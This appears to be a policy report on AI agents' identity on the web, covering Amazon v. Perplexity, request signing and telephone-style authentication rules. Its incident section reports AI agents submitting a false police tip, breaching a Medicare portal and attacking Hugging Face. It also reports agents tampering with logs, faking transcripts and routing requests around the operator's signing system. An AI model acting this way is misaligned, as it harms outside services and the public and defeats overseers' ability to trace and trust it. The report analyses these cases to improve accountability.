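Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity, mainly because of how Amazon's theory would affect other people. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, warned that it would discourage journalism and public-interest research, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Reporters and researchers often use automated tools to examine large platforms, and under that theory a platform could stop an investigation by withdrawing its permission.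 In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), EFF, a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and others in asking the court to overturn the injunction. Mozilla had a commercial interest in the outcome because it makes its own browser.

Their concern about criminal law seems to be the strongest argument on this side. If breaking a website's terms amounted to access without authorisation, private companies could decide what counts as a federal crime by rewriting their terms. A customer who compared prices on Tuesday would risk prosecution if the shop had forbidden it on Monday. EFF welcomed the ruling because it treats the people who operate the tool as the ones accessing the site. But if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could accuse her, and Goldman notes that the court didn't settle whether Amazon could bring anti-hacking claims against her.

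Goldman thinks neither side has an easy solution. Websites need some legal way to keep out hostile visitors, but they will claim more control than they need. This suggests reserving criminal law for agents that break into systems or steal from accounts, and leaving ordinary breaches of terms to contract law.

### Claims other than hacking

The court made clear in a footnote on contract law that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Amazon's original complaint contained only the two anti-hacking claims, according to HaystackID, a legal technology company. Law firms have suggested several other claims that a website might bring. The right-hand column of the table is partly inference, because courts have rarely applied these claims to AI agents.

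| Claim | Whom it might reach | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA or CDAFA | An operator whose own machines enter customers' accounts after a refusal | The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on cloud-hosted AI agents |
| Breach of contract | A user or developer who accepted the terms | A developer without an account may have accepted nothing |
| Unfair competition | A company that profits from evading the terms | The website must show that the conduct was unfair, not just unwelcome |
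| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) | Whoever sends the traffic | The website usually has to show harm to its computers |
| Copyright | Whoever copies protected text or pictures | Prices and other facts have no protection |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Whoever bypasses a technical lock on protected works | A shop's login page may not count as such a lock |

A trademark claim looks weak. Trademark law mainly prevents confusion about who makes or sells a product, and a customer who sends Comet to Amazon knows she is buying from Amazon. When the assistant presented itself as Chrome, it used Google's name, not Amazon's.

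Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. After hiQ won its argument about the CFAA, the district court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. This is encouraging for Amazon because the breach included deception about identity. But hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's agreement, and a website that sues a developer for breach of contract has to show that the developer accepted its agreement too.

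If the freelance programmer never opened an account at the hinge shop, the shop's contract is with the workshop, and the shop would have to sue its own customer or argue that the programmer wrongly induced her to break the terms. Most shops would do neither over a hidden agent that ordered and paid for forty hinges. Suing starts to make sense only when the losses are large or when, as with Perplexity, one developer serves many customers.

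### Refusing an agent that will not identify itself

The ruling lifted a court order against Perplexity, but it left Amazon free to refuse the assistant on its own. A US service can still block agents it detects, limit how many requests an account may make, put sensitive pages behind a login and ask customers to confirm payments. But if an agent gets past these measures, the service may have no claim under the CFAA against the company that designed it to do so.

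The service can also add terms about agents to its customer agreement. For example, customers opening an account might have to agree that any agent they use will identify itself and stay out of certain pages. US courts usually want evidence that the customer saw and accepted the terms, so they should be easier to enforce against an account holder than against someone who checks out as a guest. The simplest remedy for a breach is to close the account, which doesn't require a lawsuit.

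Neither the CFAA nor its California counterpart requires an agent to identify itself. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have led to the same result even if Comet's assistant had identified itself on every page. Concealment might matter more in a case against a cloud operator. If the operator changed its agent's name after a refusal, that would be good evidence that it knew it had no permission. Amazon would probably have met the same obstacle under the CFAA's separate fraud provision, which also applies only to someone who accesses a computer. That provision might seem a better fit for an agent that poses as a person, but the court did not consider it because Amazon hadn't relied on it in the appeal.

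Unless another law requires disclosure, a duty to identify an agent to an American website currently comes mainly from the website's own terms. Those terms bind only the people who have accepted them, and the website can enforce them only after it discovers the agent. An operator therefore faces little legal risk if its agent passes for a customer, pays its bills and causes no trouble.

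## Agent incidents of 2026 as a test of tracing

When an agent causes trouble, the service has to find out whose it was. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running internally got into an Australian health portal, sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and broke into the systems of another AI company. These agents should have been among the easiest to trace, because their operators are large and well known. Yet the Australian government and the Philadelphia police each learned what had happened more than eleven weeks later, when the operator told them.

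Nobody can rerun the incidents with signed requests, so what follows about the difference a signature would have made is a judgement.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

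The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank. The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator saw it.

Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police looked for the tip in the website's records only after they were notified. The police called the delay "unacceptable".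 Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

If the request had carried Anthropic's signature and the police site had checked it, the police could have known within seconds which company to call. They would also have had good reason to refuse the tip, because the site is meant for people who witnessed something, which a model doing an exercise has not. A rule against form submissions from declared agents would have blocked the tip without anyone having to judge whether it was true. The rule would also block tips that real witnesses asked agents to submit, but those witnesses could still fill in the form themselves.

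However, the police could not have required a signature from everyone. Ordinary browsers can't sign, and the form accepts anonymous tips, presumably because some witnesses are afraid to give their names. The rule would have worked only if Anthropic's test system signed its requests, which seems unlikely given how few well-known agents did so at the end of 2025. A company testing a model on random websites also has a reason not to sign, because some sites would block an agent that identifies itself and spoil the test.

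Marking the false tip as spam kept it out of the investigation even though nobody knew who had sent it, but it also hid the tip from the people most likely to complain. If a detective had read it, she would have had a street name but no witness to call back. A signature would have been much more useful then, because she could have contacted Anthropic before sending anyone to knock on doors.

Signing might also have helped Anthropic notice the problem. The signing software handles every request, so it could flag each form that a test model submits to a police or government website. Anthropic already had an ordinary log with the same information, but a company whose name is on every request has more reason to read its logs promptly, because the receiving site may otherwise complain first.

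### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened a month earlier, between about 4 and 5 a.m. AEST on 19 June. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament in November.

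OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security problems. The agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and they confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

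The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare breach |
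|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| The operator finds or documents it | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, at most 54 days later |
| The operator tells the service | 7 October, 9 days after that | 10 September, at least 29 days after that |
| Total delay | 81 days | 83 days |

The totals are almost the same, but OpenAI took at least three times as long as Anthropic to report the incident after documenting it. Better identification at the portal might have made that interval matter less, because Services Australia would not have had to wait to hear from OpenAI.

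The agent had not used an account, so Services Australia had no customer record to consult. A signature would have led straight to OpenAI, but only if someone had checked the log. The agency seems not to have noticed anything wrong before the email arrived, so it probably had no reason to check until then.

A signature also wouldn't have given the portal's operator a reason to refuse the agent at the start. The portal publishes statistics, so the operator might well want visits from an agent researching medical spending. The reason to refuse the agent arose when it went after non-public data, and it didn't depend on whose agent it was, because a secure portal would have denied that data to any member of the public. Identification therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the breach.

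Identifying the agent might have helped afterwards. After its own review, OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that its model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. If the agent had signed all its requests, Services Australia could have picked them out of the portal's logs and compared them with OpenAI's account. Internet addresses might serve the same purpose, though less reliably if other users share them.

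It is doubtful whether the agent would have signed its requests. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, a public product, but may not use the same system for internal agents.

A signature wouldn't have shortened the 36 hours the message spent in the inbox. Even a company that knows exactly which sites its agent visited may have to write to a general address, without knowing whether anyone will read the message promptly. A regulator could shorten this part of the delay at little cost by keeping a list of security contacts at public bodies and requiring somebody to watch for urgent messages.

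### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and their apparent motive was to understand how a test called ExploitGym was scored.

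Two employees of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR published their report on 26 August. They examined how the agents behaved and cooperated, not how Hugging Face traced them, so their work is more informative about the records an operator keeps than about how quickly the operator gives notice.

The agents were probably not signing their requests to Hugging Face, since OpenAI is unlikely to have set up signatures for visits it never meant them to make. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, so they might also have tried to avoid a signing system if it got in their way.

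If the requests had been signed, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI immediately and asked it to shut the agents down, which might have saved days. Hugging Face would have had ample grounds to refuse the agents' requests, but as with the Medicare portal, those grounds would have come from the attack itself. It would also have needed an identifier for each agent to tell the 700 that took part from the 500 or so that did not.

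The investigation also shows why a service should be cautious about relying on an operator's records. Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were faked. In Philadelphia and Australia, the operator's records revealed the incident. If an agent can alter those records, even an honest operator may overlook an incident or give the victim a wrong account of it. Logs kept by the receiving service are harder for the agent to reach, unless it has also broken into that service. This is a good argument for Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal that services keep their own records of agents' requests.

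Outside investigators can check an operator's account, but they usually depend on the operator for access. OpenAI could redact parts of the METR report. In the report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

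### Inside and outside the operator's signing system

In Philadelphia, the model misbehaved using the web access Anthropic had given it. An operator can arrange for its software to sign every request sent this way. The model doesn't control the signing, so its requests would identify the operator even when it misbehaves, which is a real strength of signatures. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model that ignores an instruction not to submit a form would presumably also ignore an instruction to identify itself, but it can't omit a signature that other software adds later.

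An agent can escape this system by sending its requests from a computer the operator doesn't control. Anthropic's report includes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. If such an agent used the server to visit other sites, those sites would receive requests from the server's internet address, without a signature from the agent's operator. The people running those sites might blame the server's owner. For example, an agent that took over a machine at the workshop's hosting company and then sent requests to the bank would look like one of the hosting company's customers. If it could also use the hosting company's signing key, the bank would receive a valid signature that identified the wrong operator.

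However, an agent can break into a website without leaving its operator's system. The requests the OpenAI agent used to break into the Medicare portal may have left OpenAI's network by the usual route. If so, whether they were signed would have depended on where OpenAI adds signatures. An internal research agent's requests would be unsigned if only the ChatGPT agent's browser adds them. But if all web traffic has to pass through a gateway that signs it, even requests used in an intrusion would have a signature identifying OpenAI.

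Signing at the gateway therefore seems the better choice for companies that test powerful agents, and it would cover test models and unfinished products as well as public ones. However, the gateway must be able to read requests that are normally encrypted on their way to the website, including any passwords in them, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. The operator also has to keep the signing key where no agent can reach it. The arrangement fails if an agent finds another route to the internet, so the operator still has to block all other routes.

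Anthropic took a simpler precaution by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic intends to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This requires no cooperation from websites, such as checking signatures. But it covers only evaluations and can't be extended to customers' agents that need the internet for tasks such as ordering hinges.

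Smaller operators would probably be harder to trace than Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies had detailed logs and staff to search them, and they chose to tell the services what they found. If the freelance programmer had been trying out the workshop's agent on random websites and it had sent the same tip to the Philadelphia police, the tip might have sat among the spam indefinitely. He might not have kept a log, and the police would have had no reason to look for him. A signature from his hosting company would at least have given them a company to contact.

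## Legal duties to identify callers, from telephone networks to AI agents

No law required Anthropic to sign the request that reached the Philadelphia police, or the police site to check for a signature. US law does require phone companies to sign the calls their customers make, check the signatures on calls they receive, and refuse calls from companies that are missing from a government list. These rules have been in force long enough to show what such a duty can achieve.

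### Signing a telephone call

Callers can make a phone display somebody else's number, which is called spoofing. The TRACED Act, signed into law on 30 December 2019, required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, to act against it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), large phone companies had to adopt a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023.

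An IETF working group wrote the protocols for authenticating calls, as another is now doing for Web Bot Auth. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how the system works. The company where a call starts attaches a signed record containing its name, the caller's number and a letter grade from A to C. The company that delivers the call fetches the public key from an address sent with the call and uses it to check the signature.

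The signing company uses the letter, called an attestation, to indicate how much it knows about its customer. Web Bot Auth has no equivalent. The percentages below come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus software.

| Attestation | What the signing company vouches for | Share of all calls | Robocalls among them |
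|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not the right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | Only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Even an A-level attestation doesn't indicate a call's purpose. The system examines only routing data, so it can't detect a scam or reveal that the speaker is an AI.

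Anyone can publish a Web Bot Auth key, but a phone company needs permission to sign calls. An administrator first checks the company and issues it a token, which the company can use to get a certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. Certificates expire, and the company has to show its token again to renew them. An industry body, the STI Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions for withdrawing a token.

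Under this system, some phone companies let a contractor sign calls with the contractor's own certificate, so the signature identified the wrong company. Agents on rented browsers have the same problem when Browserbase signs for the programmers who use its machines. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), which took effect that September, a contractor may still sign calls but must use the phone company's certificate. STI-GA (2026) reports that more than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,900.

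### The duty to refuse

The FCC created the Robocall Mitigation Database in 2021. Phone companies file a description of what they do to prevent illegal calls, and they may accept calls directly only from companies listed in the database. The trade association USTelecom runs the Industry Traceback Group, which finds the source of suspicious calls.

The group's head, Bercu (2025), told Congress that the power to cut a company off from the phone network gives the rules "real teeth."

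The database had 10,872 filings in April 2026, more than five times the number of companies authorised to sign. A company can be listed without signing calls, for example because its older equipment can't carry a signature. The duty to refuse a call depends on which company hands it over, not on the call itself, so an unsigned call from a listed company can still get through.

### One call, from signature to traceback

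On 1 May 2026, three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics got calls on their mobile phones from someone who claimed to be from the company's IT department and wanted internal emails. The phones displayed Blue-Grace's own toll-free number. The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026) describes how investigators traced the calls.

Blue-Grace's phone company had assigned the number, so it could have signed the call with an A if a real employee had made it on Blue-Grace's phone system. The phone company confirmed that these calls had not come from its network. The FCC did not say in its letter whether anyone had signed them, or at what level.

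The Industry Traceback Group traces a call by asking the company that delivered it which company handed it over, then asking that company the same question, and so on. In this case, it traced the calls to RGTN, a company with a New York address that had brought them into the United States. RGTN had received them from TheSwissXperts in Switzerland, which had received them from a company called GUGUcompany. GUGUcompany didn't reply, so the investigators never learned who had made the calls.

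The FCC wrote to RGTN on 24 August, 115 days after the calls. It also listed other suspicious calls that RGTN had carried for TheSwissXperts, including a hoax that led to about 500 people being evacuated from a conference in New Jersey. RGTN had 48 hours to reduce the illegal traffic and 14 days to investigate, block the calls it had let in and report back. If RGTN failed to comply, the FCC could eventually order every company that takes calls directly from RGTN to block all of those calls. It could also start proceedings to remove RGTN from the database.

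TheSwissXperts was itself in the database, so being listed did not guarantee good conduct. But the FCC could put pressure on the company that let the calls in without finding the caller or having any power over GUGUcompany. In a case that had gone further, the FCC removed a company called Belthrough from the database and ordered its direct partners to block its traffic within 30 days, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026).

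### How much the system catches

TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls in August 2026 still had a signature when they arrived, the highest share it has recorded. Eleven months earlier, the share was 38.0% (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). TNS (2026), which also sells services to phone companies, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest ones was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

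A call with an A is less likely to be a robocall, but the A isn't a reliable sign that the caller is honest. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. In 65% of the Industry Traceback Group's 2025 investigations, the company where the suspicious call started had signed it, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. About 75 investigations involved a spoofed number with an A, and about 45 involved spoofed calls with an A from a hacked calling platform.

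Blocking every call with a low attestation would be a poor solution. Of 10,000 calls in TransNexus' August data, about 800 had a C attestation, and only 62 of those were robocalls. A phone company that blocked all 800 would stop 738 calls that weren't robocalls and still let through about 54 robocalls with an A attestation.

The FCC has removed many companies from the database, but this has had little effect on who can sign calls. In August 2025, it removed 185 companies and then more than 1,200 others. It removed 14 more on 2 September 2026 and gave the rest of the industry two days to start blocking them (FCC, 2026). Those 14 had failed to correct their filings, which does not show that they had made illegal calls. STI-GA reports that only seven companies faced losing their signing tokens in 2025 because the FCC had deleted their filings. That year, 99 lost theirs for not paying fees.

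### What the rules can take credit for

Americans have received between about 50 billion and 55 billion robocalls a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, which uses estimates from the call-blocking company YouMail. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, the highest monthly figure in a year. But these totals include appointment reminders and other legal calls. About half of July's robocalls were telemarketing or suspected scams.

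Figures for illegal calls look better. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call based Fraud* (2025) reports that scam robocalls have fallen more than 80% from their peak and credits tracing and enforcement, though USTelecom has an interest in the success of a system it helps run. In the 2025 fiscal year, complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about illegal robocalls were also well below their 2017 peak, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). That peak came almost four years before large companies had to sign calls, so signing can't explain the whole decline.

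The effect of signatures is hard to isolate because call-blocking apps, prosecutions and better detection arrived over the same period. The Congressional Research Service says some people credit STIR/SHAKEN with an 11% fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but it considers the system's effect on total volume difficult to pinpoint.

The rules more plausibly sped up tracing, because a signature identifies the company that vouched for a call. The average investigation passed through 5.9 companies in 2023 and 4.9 in 2024, according to figures published by the FCC (2025). The drop is consistent with that explanation, but a change in the kinds of calls investigated could also have caused it.

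Fraudsters also adapted. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) describes them moving from foreign internet-based phone companies to "SIM boxes" in the United States, which place calls through the major mobile networks. Automated text messages, which have no comparable signing system or database, rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, but a rule for agents that covered websites but not programming interfaces would encourage a similar shift to those interfaces.

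### Who could play the phone company's part

The phone company checks a call's signature, so the person who answers doesn't have to. The hinge shop is more like the person who answers than like the phone company, so a law that copied the telephone rules would require some company between the agent and the shop to do the checking.

Content delivery networks could take the role of the company that delivers the call. They already check signatures for many websites, and a duty on a few of them would reach far more sites than a regulator could contact. However, the rule would not cover sites that don't use such a network, and it would strengthen companies whose private lists already worry critics.

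Hosting companies more closely resemble the phone company where a call starts, because they have accounts and payment details for the people who rent their machines. A host could attach a similar attestation to an agent's request. An A might mean that the host had verified both the builder and the user's permission, a B that it had verified only the builder, and a C that it was just passing the request on. The telephone figures are a reason for caution about relying on such grades, because a host earns money from the customers it is supposed to vet.

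Phone companies have the same conflict of interest. One analysis submitted to the FCC attributed 80% of the illegal calls in its sample to 25 companies. Other phone companies kept accepting their traffic, and state attorneys general are now investigating larger phone companies over calls from repeat offenders, according to the Idaho Attorney General's *Attorney General Labrador Begins Phase 2 of Operation Robocall Roundup*. In May 2026, the FCC proposed making every phone company verify the identity and ownership of the companies it takes calls from, monitor their traffic, and cut them off if they are likely sources of illegal calls.

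Payment networks may be the best fit. They have contracts with the banks and merchants that use them, and they can stop a transaction before any money moves. But they could enforce only rules about card purchases. An agent could copy pages or send false tips without using a payment network.

The analogy fails most clearly for agents that don't sign their requests. A phone company can reach the US network only through another company, which can refuse its calls. An agent can reach the hinge shop through any internet connection, and the internet provider usually can't read the encrypted request. The shop could refuse traffic from unregistered hosting companies, but that wouldn't stop an agent running on the office manager's laptop or one using a residential proxy, which disguises the source of a request much as a SIM box disguises the source of a call.

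Phone numbers are also scarcer than domain names, and the government controls who gets them. On 19 November 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers (Phillips 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

### What AI law requires now

Most existing disclosure laws protect people who might mistake a machine for a person. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement.

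The first of these duties would apply if the workshop's agent telephoned the hinge shop and spoke to a sales assistant, but if the agent ordered through the website, there might be no person to inform. A mark in the text of a message would show that an AI had produced the text, but not who had sent it.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to deceive a person in California about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. It covers only public websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and it expressly places no duty on the platforms. The law would not apply to a bot using the hinge shop's site, because the site has too few visitors and the bot would be dealing with software, not a person.

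Telling a person "I am an AI" is a separate task from proving an identity to a machine. If the false tip in Philadelphia had carried a disclosure, a detective would have known that it came from an AI, but not whom to call about it. A signature could have given her that information.

| Law or bill | Who has to act | Who receives the information | Must the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (duty to inform) | The AI system's provider | A person | No |
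| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | A person | No |
| US telephone rules | The phone company | Another phone company | Yes |
| EU payment rules | A licensed payment company | The customer's bank | Yes |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (US bill) | Whoever runs the crawler | The website | Apparently not |

The EU's payment rules come closest to a duty to identify software to a service. A company that starts payments from a customer's account must identify itself to the bank every time, and since September 2019 it has needed a recognised certificate to do so. The bank may refuse access only for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. These rules were written for licensed companies rather than AI agents, so they would help the workshop's agent only if it paid through such a company.

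No country seems to have a general law that requires services to check the identity of AI agents. The nearest AI-specific proposal, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, is still a bill, and press reports say it would place a duty on crawlers rather than on websites. Another bill in Congress would protect human listeners by requiring robocalls to disclose when they use AI to imitate a person. China's planned identity layer would let businesses verify that an agent belongs to a real person, which is different from requiring them to.

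### What a duty on services would have to specify

A legislature would first have to decide who is covered. The FCC was still proposing to clarify what counts as a "voice service provider" in July 2026, more than six years after the TRACED Act, and "AI agent" is harder to define. A rule could avoid some of this difficulty by covering actions instead. For example, banks and payment networks might have to check the identity of any software that makes a payment above a certain amount, whether or not it contains an AI model. Neither the hinge shop nor a website that only publishes articles would then have a new duty.

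The law would also have to state what proof is enough. A valid signature from an unknown domain name shouldn't count. A regulator could require a key registered to a legal entity, with the signature covering the amount and recipient of any payment. A host that signs for its customers should also have to identify the agent's builder, as phone companies now have to use their own certificates. Somebody would have to audit the hosts' claims, because an "A" rating from a careless host would be as unreliable as one from a careless phone company.

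Small operators need a cheap way to comply. The smallest phone companies pay $450 a year to take part in the signing system, while the largest pay up to $97,500. A freelance programmer might be able to pay $450 but probably couldn't handle the paperwork, so a host could register him along with its other customers. Exempting small operators would be simpler, but it would leave out many of the builders whom regulators already have trouble finding. Congress allowed extensions for phone companies facing hardship, and only two kinds remained by December 2025, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025).

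The telephone rules offer a useful model for foreign AI agents. The FCC holds the first US company that accepts a foreign call responsible for letting it in, as it did with RGTN. A payment network or content delivery network could be similarly responsible for the foreign operators it admits. STI-GA also lets foreign phone companies sign calls if the calls come from US numbers. A bill now in Congress would require phone companies to post a bond before doing business, which would leave some money to collect if they disappeared. If agent companies had to do the same, a large bond could effectively ban small foreign ones.

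Mistaken refusals are the hardest part to settle fairly. Under the telephone rules, a company that blocks another after an FCC warning has legal protection if it follows the procedure, so the blocked company and its customers bear most of the loss. The rules include some safeguards, such as notice, a chance to correct the problem and special protection for emergency calls. STI-GA also moved slowly after the mass removals because some companies had a second valid filing or quickly corrected the first.

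Even a short delay could be too long for an agent's user. A phone company that loses its token for not paying may wait up to five business days after it pays to get the token back. If the workshop's agent lost its registration on Monday because of someone else's clerical error and had to wait that long, the hinges wouldn't arrive by Thursday. During the 2025 US government shutdown, the administrator couldn't finish vetting new phone companies because it depended on FCC databases that were offline or out of date.

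A fairer rule would protect a service from liability only if the service explained its decision to the operator and offered a quick way to appeal. If the service had relied on a faulty register, the register's owner could compensate the user for any provable loss. That would encourage the owner to correct mistakes quickly, but it might also make the owner reluctant to remove anyone. The office manager should still be able to place the order herself during the dispute.
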